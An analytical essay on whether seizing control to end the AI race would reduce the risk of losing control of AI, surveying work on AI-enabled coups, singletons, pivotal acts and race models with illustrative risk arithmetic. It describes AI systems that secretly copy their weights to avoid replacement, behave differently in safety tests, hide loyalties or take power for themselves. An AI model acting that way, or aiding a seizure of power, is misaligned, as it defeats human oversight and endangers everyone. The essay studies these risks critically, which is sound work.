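# Would seizing control to end the AI race lower the risk of losing control of AI?

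## What losing control of AI means and how seizing power bears on it

Loss of control of AI means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A separate danger is that a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize decisive power by illegitimate means. The two are connected because anyone who takes power through AI systems has to rely on those systems to keep obeying. This is usually treated as a reason not to try. One reply is that a ruler with no competitors could slow AI development and spend more on making it safe, so a seizure would leave the world less exposed to loss of control than continued competition would.

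### Loss of control and misalignment

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the worry of losing control of AI early in the history of computing. Current definitions share a core meaning but differ in details such as whether control must be hard or impossible to regain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 29 governments backed, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and leaves open whether they might regain it.

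Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They sorted a dozen scenarios from the literature by how much harm an event would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. "Deviations" cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent; their example is human extinction. The debate about seizing power concerns the bounded and strict kinds, because people could deal with deviations without overthrowing a government.

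Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, rent computing power and move money, and later decides to replace it. Before the switch, the agent copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to servers the company does not know about and pays for them out of its own earnings. Deleting the original would not stop the copy, and the company would have no way to switch the copy off. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some existing agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running.

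Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which in training had always been the same as reaching the coin. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward the wrong thing. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more likely to answer correctly.

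People lose control of a misaligned system only if it is also able to undermine human oversight and they deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The coin-collecting agent had the wrong goal but no means of doing harm with it. More capable systems pursue a mistaken goal more effectively, and the mistake is harder to find. Early evidence suggests that these systems are more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewards by accident. People also have stronger reasons to give them access to money, infrastructure and weapons.

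Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some find human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

By late 2026 the question had become more pressing inside AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. AI agents do much of the research at leading laboratories, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that developers have also automated major parts of safety and oversight. Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has not kept up. Its methods remain imperfect, and some models can recognise a safety test and behave differently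 in it, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. The same document, from July 2026, judges that current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control but that evidence for each of the relevant abilities is growing.

### Seizing power with AI

Coups have always needed people to cooperate. A general needs soldiers who follow orders, a president who wants to be rid of the courts needs officials who go along, and whoever wins needs a population that keeps the country running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. If machines can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and engineers, a leader no longer has to win those people over, and they can no longer stop the leader by refusing to cooperate.

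In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives an example of how rulers have depended on the people they govern. After a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the new rulers handed power back to a more democratic government. They could not run the country without the people who objected to them. A ruler with sufficiently powerful AI might use it to replace those people.

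The systems that Forethought has in mind surpass top human experts in the fields that matter most for taking power, and a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of them by 2030. The report names three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty: the AI systems that take over work in the army, the government or an AI company may answer to one leader and not to the law.
- Secret loyalty: a system may appear to serve an institution while it covertly serves someone else, and auditors may fail to notice.
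- Exclusive access: a few people may have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

On this account, the people most likely to attempt a seizure are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, which build the most advanced systems. A seizure is the illegitimate taking of decisive power. It can be sudden, as in a military coup, or gradual, as when an elected president removes all checks on their power one by one. A parliament that lawfully merges several AI projects into one has not seized power, and neither have governments that agree by treaty to slow down.

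The controller is the person or group in command after a successful seizure. Forethought mostly discusses power over a single country, but argues that rapid AI progress might give the leading country extreme dominance over all others, so a coup there could in effect give control of the world. Whether control is national or global matters for the argument about competition, because a controller who rules one country and faces an equally advanced rival abroad still has someone to race against.

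### The parallel with AI takeover

The most deliberate form of losing control of AI is an AI takeover, in which a superhuman AI takes power for itself. In an AI-enabled seizure, a superhuman AI takes power for a small group. The two threats develop in much the same way and differ only at the end, in whose interest the AI serves. AI systems become better than people at the things that win power. Institutions come to depend on them, or one project gets so far ahead that nobody else can check what it is doing. The systems then act for an interest that the rest of society did not choose, and people have no effective way to resist.

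The resemblance is closest in the case of secret loyalties. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, observes that a secretly loyal system is almost the same as a deceptively misaligned one, which acts as though it shared its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible first, because a secretly loyal system has a whole team of humans or AIs training it to pass every test. A system that schemes for itself has to work out how to pass them alone and without practice.

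Many safeguards protect against both losing control of AI and someone using it to seize power. Audits for hidden aims in a model are useful whether a chief executive planted those aims or they arose by accident in training. Security that stops anyone from tampering with a model also helps against both dangers.

Solving alignment would remove much of the danger that AI takes power for itself, but not the danger that someone uses AI to seize power, because a system that reliably does what one person wants is exactly what a would-be ruler needs. Forethought expects a risk of coups whether or not developers solve alignment. If they solve it, someone can align the systems to a few people instead of to the public good. If they fail and the failure is obvious, few people would dare to stage a coup with such systems. If they fail but the systems seem obedient, a coup might succeed for a while, until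 the AI systems take power themselves.

### The warning and the reply

The usual warning to anyone who would seize power through AI is that the AI may not stay obedient. Everyone else bears that risk too, without having had a say in it. On AXRP, Davidson gives the example of a president who wrongly believes that the AI systems controlling a robot army are loyal. The coup succeeds, but the president has laid the groundwork for an AI takeover, and misaligned systems eventually replace the president.

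Filan hopes the warning would deter company leaders, at least, a good deal. The head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, and one who is 95% sure that a system has no hidden aims of its own would still be accepting a 5% chance of hastening disaster.

Davidson is only partly convinced. A company might have good evidence that its system is trustworthy, for instance from sophisticated internal tests that nobody has trained the system to pass. If its leaders were already willing to release the system widely given the odds of misalignment, Davidson doubts that training it to be loyal to them would make it much more likely to be misaligned. Filan answers that to carry out a coup, the plotters would also have to spread the system further and faster than they otherwise would. Davidson grants this and concludes that the warning works to the extent that leaders already worry about misalignment,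 but expects that many of them will not worry much.

Davidson's doubt rests on comparing the danger of a coup with what the companies would have done anyway. The reply in favour of seizing control extends the same comparison. It may appeal most to people who take misalignment seriously and see their rivals pressing ahead regardless, and these are the people the warning should deter.

They fear a race in which developers or states move faster, or spend less on safety, because they expect others to overtake them. The pressure is real, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes companies that face a trade-off between releasing products sooner and investing in reducing risk, and deployers under pressure to economise on safeguards that take time or money. A controller without rivals would, in principle, be free of this pressure. Even Forethought, which regards a coup as wholly illegitimate,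 accepts that lawfully centralising AI development in a single project could weaken the race and allow more investment in safety. It still advises against centralising unless other risks make it necessary, because a single project would make a coup easier.

The question is whether ending competition would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than the seizure itself would add. This is narrower than whether a seizure would be good, because a controller might lower that risk and still commit atrocities, or rule indefinitely with an AI workforce that never strikes or disobeys.

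Some simple arithmetic shows what the reply has to establish. Let *s* be the chance that people lose control of AI through the seizure, *c* the chance that they lose it later under the controller, and *b* the chance that they lose it if there is no seizure and competition continues. Leaving failed attempts aside, the seizure lowers the overall risk only if

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c* < *b*.

If *s* is Filan's one in twenty and *b* is, purely for illustration, 10%, the controller would have to reduce the later risk to about 5.3%, a little over half the risk under competition, just to break even. If continued competition carried a risk of only 5%, even a controller who made AI perfectly safe from then on would only break even.

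## The argument that a single controller would be safer

At its strongest, the argument for seizing control to make AI safer has five premises:

1. Racing causes much of the risk of losing control of AI.
2. A successful seizure would end the race.
3. With no rivals, the controller would slow down and do good alignment work.
4. The seizure would add less risk than it removes.
5. No better way of ending the race is available.

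The argument has some merit. A company that stops for six months to examine a suspicious model may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so even a cautious company has a reason to continue. A controller in no danger of being overtaken could keep a model in testing for years and put the best researchers to work on alignment. It would also have a selfish reason to be careful, because an AI takeover would take away the power it had just seized. The seizure would happen only once, whereas competition creates new danger each time a developer trains a stronger model. Governments may also need years to negotiate a treaty, and the systems it was meant to prevent may exist by then.

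Any gain in safety has to come from ending the race. A seizure would add no safety if developers would lose control of AI even with all the time they wanted, and it would add little if a rival abroad kept racing or the controller kept hurrying. The argument also has to rule out better alternatives, because a seizure could be safer than the race but more dangerous than an agreement to stop.

The premises draw on several writers, none of whom puts forward the whole argument.

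### Bostrom's singleton

The idea that a world without rivals could escape arms races is older than the current AI industry. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

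According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. In an arms race, each side might prefer that everyone stop, but none dares to stop alone. An authority above all of them can order them to stop and enforce the order. This is the main reason to think that seizing control would end the AI race.

Besides a dictatorship, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone adopts. Any of these could stop a race. Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports having some effective world authority, but gives no reason to prefer one that a small group set up illegitimately. Bostrom even says that a singleton, if created early enough, might prevent a state, an elite or an individual from gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else.

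The definition also rules out a controller who has an equally powerful rival abroad, or whose own generals or AI systems could take over.

Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad, because "all the eggs are in one basket." When one state among many ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model, and inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it. A bad singleton has no neighbours to correct it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. Bostrom adds that creating a singleton by force, in a world where opponents have significant power, could bring harms and risks of its own, as could trying to prevent one.

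### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, gives a more urgent reason for stopping everyone else. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that developers have to solve alignment within a time limit that their rivals set. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest developers all held back, they would only delay that moment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. A careful company cannot escape the problem by building only weak, safe systems, since a careless one may build something stronger six months later.

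Yudkowsky concludes that when only one or a few projects have sufficiently powerful AI, they must use it to stop anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. Such a step is called a pivotal act. His stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run most advanced AI. *AGI Ruin* does not recommend this, and uses the example only to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

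The term "pivotal act" covers more than forcibly stopping other projects. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a reference article on a website about alignment, defines pivotal acts as actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It says that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. In one of its examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years of working time per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

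This example comes close to what a defender of seizure hopes for from a controller without rivals. The benefit comes from the unhurried research that winning makes possible. Arbital illustrates the standard with a deck of cards, dealt until an ace appears, in which red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. Changing the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, but slowing the deal by 1% is not. A controller who delayed the first superintelligence by a few years but did nothing useful with that time would only have slowed the deal. The article classes a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

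A pivotal act is good by definition, so anyone who calls a seizure of control a pivotal act is assuming that it would turn out well, which is the point in dispute. Some pivotal acts, such as making people much more intelligent, also wouldn't require anyone to seize power.

*AGI Ruin* also contains a serious objection to seizing control. Yudkowsky denies that there are any weak pivotal acts, which an AI could perform while being too weak to do great harm. A system able to stop every other project could also kill everyone, and its operators would have to get its alignment right on the first critical try. Yudkowsky compares running such a system to running a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain its safety features. If he is right, an AI better able to end the race would also be more dangerous to use.

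In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless there is a major change of course, so he would settle for a pivotal AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who puts the risk of continued competition at 10% or 30% does not have that reason to accept those odds.

### Herd's case for one controller

Seth Herd reaches a similar conclusion in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), but starts from the more hopeful assumption that developers align AI well enough for it to follow its owners' orders. Herd argues that if nobody stops these systems from spreading, more and more people will own AI that can improve itself and invent weapons. Any of these owners could order their AI to hide, grow stronger and attack.

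Herd compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. In ordinary life people often meet again, so fear of retaliation discourages betrayal. Here the first to attack would probably win for good, leaving the others no chance to retaliate, and the number of players keeps growing. Herd expects that the first groups to control such AI will foresee this and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. The hope is that they declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits so that other governments accept it, enforce it with as little force as possible, and use the time to build an AI that has good values of its own and doesn't just obey.

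A reader objected that Herd could not claim both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act is too hard, because an attacker who cannot stop others from building AI later has not really won. Herd replied that a pivotal act might succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst person might perform it, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction and someone more selfish may not. This counts against the case for seizure, because the person most ready to seize power may be the least likely to use it carefully.

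In 2026 Herd took the argument further in a written debate with the blogger cousin_it about how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people. They exchanged drafts in private and revised them about ten times over a month, but still disagreed at the end.

Herd thinks that most people are basically good in good circumstances, and that secure, absolute power would be the best circumstance. Past rulers feared being overthrown, depended on flatterers for information and profited from exploiting their subjects. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could get the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. On this view, power has appeared to corrupt because people had to compete for it, and a ruler of average decency would probably become a better one over decades or centuries of security. Herd still puts the chance of a truly horrible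 outcome at 1–10% if one of the people most likely to gain control of such AI did so, and calls the uncertainty large.

Herd argues that giving everyone powerful AI looks worse, because defence would have to keep up with attack for every kind of weapon that AI might invent. To stop people from building such weapons, somebody would have to watch everyone closely, which would concentrate power anyway.

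According to cousin_it, history is evidence against this, because rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. Leopold II, for example, was good to Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese. Herd replies that the Congo suffered because of the rubber trade, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and that this did not protect them. cousin_it also argues that spreading power to the people it affects has usually worked well, as in India, where famines that killed millions under British rule ended with independence. cousin_it does not think AI changes this, since defences improve along with weapons and someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement.

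cousin_it adds that rulers want advisers who agree with them and will want the same from their AI. A flattering AI could let a ruler drift into a private world where other people seem less and less real. Herd considers this unlikely, because a superintelligence would have to be good at telling truth from fiction, and a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it. The disagreement also matters for loss of control, because a controller who wants agreement may not want to hear that the AI is misaligned.

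Still, both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, or that it act on good values instead of obeying particular people. In their exchange, Herd said that people should pursue neither a single controller nor powerful AI for everyone, and called a slowdown or pause better than either. Herd compares these two outcomes because they seem the most likely results of the current path, and thinks a single controller may be the less bad one.

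Most of the debate is about what people would do with AI that obeys them, so it assumes that they keep control of it. Herd does consider the danger of badly misaligned AI, and leans towards concentrating power because more parties racing towards superintelligence means more chances for one of them to build a misaligned one. Without that danger, Herd would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it.

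That is a reason to want fewer parties, but it doesn't justify seizing control. Herd mainly compares one controller with a world in which most people have powerful AI, whereas the current frontier race involves a few companies and governments. Herd thinks people could survive for a time, though not indefinitely, with a handful of governments each controlling a superintelligence. A small cooperative group in charge of one system also seems safer to Herd than a single ruler.

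### Who defends a seizure and who only wants fewer projects

Many proposals that sound like a seizure of control would be lawful, or would not give decisive power to a small group. Some people want the United States and its allies to build superintelligence first, in a single large programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A government could do this lawfully, leaving courts and elections in place. Forethought's point about a single project weakening the race also concerns lawful centralisation.

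Other writers suggest that life under a single controller might be tolerable, without saying that anyone should overthrow a government to create one. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that most people might do well even if governments monopolised superintelligence, and even under an extreme dictatorship, because there would be so much wealth to go round.

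A plan from about 2013 comes closer to endorsing a takeover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hoped to build a "Friendly AI" that would change the world. Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of the plan, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that it was bad even given what people knew then. A commenter on the essay describes the proposal as building a Friendly AI to take over the world and so reduce existential risk. The commenter accepts that the project would probably expose everyone to dire risk by doing something most of the world did not want, but sees no way to avoid this, because someone else would build the AI while the project waited for consent. The plan would give power to an AI with good values rather than to a human ruler, but the reasoning is close to the argument for seizure.

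MIRI and Yudkowsky have since turned to governments. MIRI (2024) reports that in 2023 it began seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that only an effective treaty shutting AI down would count as a success.

Readers disagree about how far *AGI Ruin* endorses force. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch writes that Yudkowsky seems to favour a forceful act by AI. Critch criticises plans to shut down other projects forcibly in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, as summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, lists a company taking over the world as one way to stop competitors, though it calls itself a very rough draft.

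### Comparing the risks

The simple comparison between a seizure and continued competition left failed attempts aside. Including them takes five quantities, and *s* now stands for the chance of success:

- *q* is the baseline risk: the chance that people lose control of AI if nobody attempts a seizure and the race continues.
- *a* is the chance that the AI takes control for itself during the attempt.
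- *s* is the chance that the seizure succeeds, provided the AI has not taken control.
- *r* is the chance that people lose control later, under the successful controller.
- *f* is the chance that they lose control later if the attempt fails.

An attempted seizure lowers the risk only if

*a* + (1 − *a*) × [*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*] < *q*.

The part in square brackets is the later risk, averaged over the attempt's success and failure. It applies only if the AI did not take control during the attempt, so the formula multiplies it by 1 − *a*.

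Suppose that *q* is 0.30, *a* is 0.10, *r* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.40. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. They assume, generously, that the controller cuts the later risk to a third of the baseline. They also assume that a failed attempt raises the risk above the baseline, for instance because it leaves rivals more frightened and more hurried.

If the attempt is as likely to fail as to succeed, the average later risk is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.225, and adding the 0.10 from the attempt gives a total of 0.325, which is higher than the baseline. With an 80% chance of success, the total falls to 0.244, which is lower than the baseline. The attempt reduces the total risk only if its chance of success is above about 59%.

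| Chance that AI takes control in the attempt (*a*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Later risk under the controller (*r*) | Later risk after failure (*f*) | Total risk, against a baseline of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.244 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.328 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.325 |

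In the last row, the seizure is certain to succeed, but the controller keeps hurrying and cuts the later risk only to 25%. The total risk is still above the baseline because the attempt itself carries a 10% chance of disaster. With that chance of disaster, even a guaranteed success lowers the total risk only if the controller brings the later risk below about 22%.

The result is also sensitive to how trustworthy the AI is during the attempt. If *a* doubles to 0.20, the break-even chance of success rises from 59% to about 92%. If *a* is above roughly 0.22, no chance of success is high enough, even if the controller does everything right afterwards.

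A seizure could lower the total risk if the baseline were much higher. For example, continued competition might carry a 95% risk of losing control of AI, and so might a failed seizure. If attempting a seizure carried a 50% chance of immediate AI takeover and otherwise had an 80% chance of success, and a successful controller kept the later risk at 10%, the total risk would fall to about 64%. This is why people who expect near-certain disaster can find desperate measures reasonable, while others who hold the same view of coups but expect less risk from competition do not.

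The baseline risk of 0.30 applies if the race continues. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries together build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development. They could then halt work on frontier AI until there was good reason to believe it could resume safely, which might take decades. If such an agreement lowered the risk to 0.20, a seizure that lowered it to 0.244 would be the worse choice, though still better than continuing the race.

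The five quantities do not vary independently. Suppose the leading AI systems share a hidden flaw that makes them seem obedient until they have enough power to resist. That flaw would make continued competition more dangerous, which on its own would strengthen the case for a seizure. But it would also make a seizure more dangerous, because whoever seized control would rely on the same systems to do it and would still have them afterward.

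For example, suppose the flaw raises the baseline from 0.30 to 0.50. If nothing else changed, an attempt with an 80% chance of success would cut the risk by about half, to 0.244. But if the flaw also raised *a* to 0.30, *r* to 0.25 and *f* to 0.60, the total would be 0.524, slightly worse than leaving the race alone. Getting through the seizure without an AI takeover would be only weak evidence that the flaw was absent, since a system with hidden aims might cooperate to remove the people who could have stopped it. Fear that today's AI is secretly untrustworthy is therefore a poor reason to seize power with it. The case is better if the systems are mostly sound and the danger comes from haste, which a controller could stop.

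## How much of the risk comes from racing

A controller could remove only the haste that competition causes. Developers may also hurry because they are ambitious or impatient, or because they think the danger is small, and those reasons would remain after their rivals were gone. Measuring how much risk racing adds would require comparing the present race with a world that has no rivals but is otherwise the same, including in how difficult alignment is. Nobody can observe that world, so the evidence consists of simple models of races, a few researchers' estimates of how much extra time would help, and the experience of 2026, when two leading AI companies slowed down while their competitors were free to carry on.

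### A model in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

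Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability, µ, is large, the more capable team usually wins whatever precautions it takes, but when µ is small, a little corner-cutting can decide the race.

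Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so the cost is ε/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

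*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

which leaves a chance of disaster of 1 − µ / (*e* × *n*). If µ is at least *e* × *n*, cutting corners doesn't pay and every team chooses total safety.

Suppose µ and *e* both equal 1, and two teams start at total safety. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. This raises its expected payoff by 0.01, while the added danger lowers it by only 0.005. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both keep cutting until they reach a level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and the race has reduced each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25.

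With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
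|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their capabilities, because they can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting corners. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin over the runner-up divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so close races are the most dangerous. With an enmity of 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

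Adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

All this supports the claim that racing can cause much of the risk. But in the model, there are also ways to lower the risk without removing anyone. When teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', halving the enmity between two teams cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A seizure would reduce the number of teams by force, and any remaining rivals would probably be more hostile than before.

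### A developer with no rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* does not cover the case of a lone team, and its formulas assume at least one rival. But its set-up implies that a lone team would choose total safety, making the chance of disaster zero. The team would win at any level of safety, so its expected payoff would equal its safety level, *s*.

The model's assumptions guarantee this result, so it gives less support for a single controller than it seems to. In the model, speed is useful only for winning, but a real developer might also want AI sooner to cure diseases or make money. The model also assumes that any team can reach total safety by going slowly enough, and whether that is true is part of the debate about alignment.

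A small change to the model shows how much the value of speed matters. Suppose full precautions would delay AI long enough to reduce the value of success by a share *d*, and partial precautions would reduce it proportionally less. A lone team that chose safety level *s* would then expect a payoff of *s* × (1 − *d* × *s*). Total safety is still its best choice if *d* is no more than one half, but above that the best level is 1 / (2 × *d*). If 80% of the value would be lost to delay, the team would choose a safety level of 0.625 and accept a 37.5% chance of disaster even without a rival. The numbers are only illustrative, but it seems that a slightly impatient controller could still be very careful, while a very impatient one could bring back most of the danger of a two-team race.

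*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into several parts. One is discounting, or valuing benefits less the later they arrive. Another is the shared hazard, since a developer that goes faster endangers others as well as itself and has little selfish reason to count their losses. Only the rest comes from the contest to be first. Removing every rival would end that contest, but whoever took control could still discount the future and would still be risking other people's lives.

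The same paper cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that supports the case for seizing control. In their model, splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Having fewer developers would therefore leave more resources for safety, even if the people involved were no more responsible than before, but lawful mergers would have the same effect.

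Competition can also push developers toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial rivalry drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" counteracts it. When people choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has an interest in promoting this account. If it is even partly right, though, a seizure would end a pressure for safety along with the pressure for speed, because researchers who disliked the controller's methods would have no other frontier developer to join.

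### Rivals who would rather slow down

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make deals. Real developers watch one another and may be willing to slow down if others do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argued in a 2026 essay that people too readily treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice.

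Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each puts the chance of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, in which case any survivors live under the rival's order. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has good reason to rush too. But if the chance of extinction is only 10% when both go slowly, a country whose rival is holding back would raise that chance from 10% to 50% by rushing, and might well decide that winning is not worth the added risk.

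This resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each will go after smaller game if it expects the others to. It can be stable for both sides to rush or for both to hold back, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do. A government that announces that its rival will never cooperate may bring about the race it fears. Carlsmith also points out that real players can be worse than either game suggests, because some do not believe in the danger and would rush regardless of what anyone else did.

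The level of risk also matters in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which analyses a game between two developers. If both always play safe, they earn an average of 59 points each. If one turns reckless, it earns 121.6 points provided it escapes disaster, and the safe one earns 5.4. If both are reckless, they earn 68 each provided they escape disaster. When the chance of disaster from recklessness is below about 52%, both end up reckless. Between 52% and 92%, either both play safe or both are reckless, and in either case neither would switch alone. Above 92%, both play safe.

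In this game, a disaster doesn't harm the safe developer. But losing control of AI could harm everyone, so a developer who held back alone might suffer just as much from a reckless rival's disaster. That would make it harder for developers to stop racing once they had begun.

Secrecy also makes a race harder to avoid. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two developers who discover each other's acceleration only after a delay. A race is one possible stable outcome, however short the delay. The developers can also hold each other to a safe pace, because each expects the other to start racing once it discovers cheating. When the risk is low, this threat is too weak to deter cheating. At intermediate risk, it works only if discovery comes quickly enough. When the risk is high, both prefer to go slowly whatever the delay.

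Racing may create a large risk even among rivals who would all slow down together if they could check on one another. In that case, better monitoring would remove the same risk that a seizure of control is meant to remove. A seizure has more to offer when at least one important rival would race no matter what.

### Estimates of what more time would be worth

Few people have put numbers on how far the risk would fall with more time. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did so in October 2025 for five situations that require progressively less political will:

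- Plan A: strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to very capable AI.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years of lead time for a focused effort.
- Plan C: a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment.
- Plan D: a small team inside a company works on the risk with limited computing power and little support from the institution around it.
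- Plan E: hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. A defender of seizure might attribute the 68-percentage-point difference to racing. On that reading, a seizure would be worth attempting even with a 73% chance of immediate AI takeover, provided it otherwise always succeeded and left the controller in the position of Plan A.

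But the plans differ in much more than time. Plan A assumes that governments care enough about misalignment to cooperate for a decade and pay for the research, while Plan E assumes that almost nobody is trying to address misalignment. A company in Plan E could have the same lead over its rivals as one in Plan C but not use it for safety. Plan A also still has rivals, because its governments remain independent and have agreed to cooperate.

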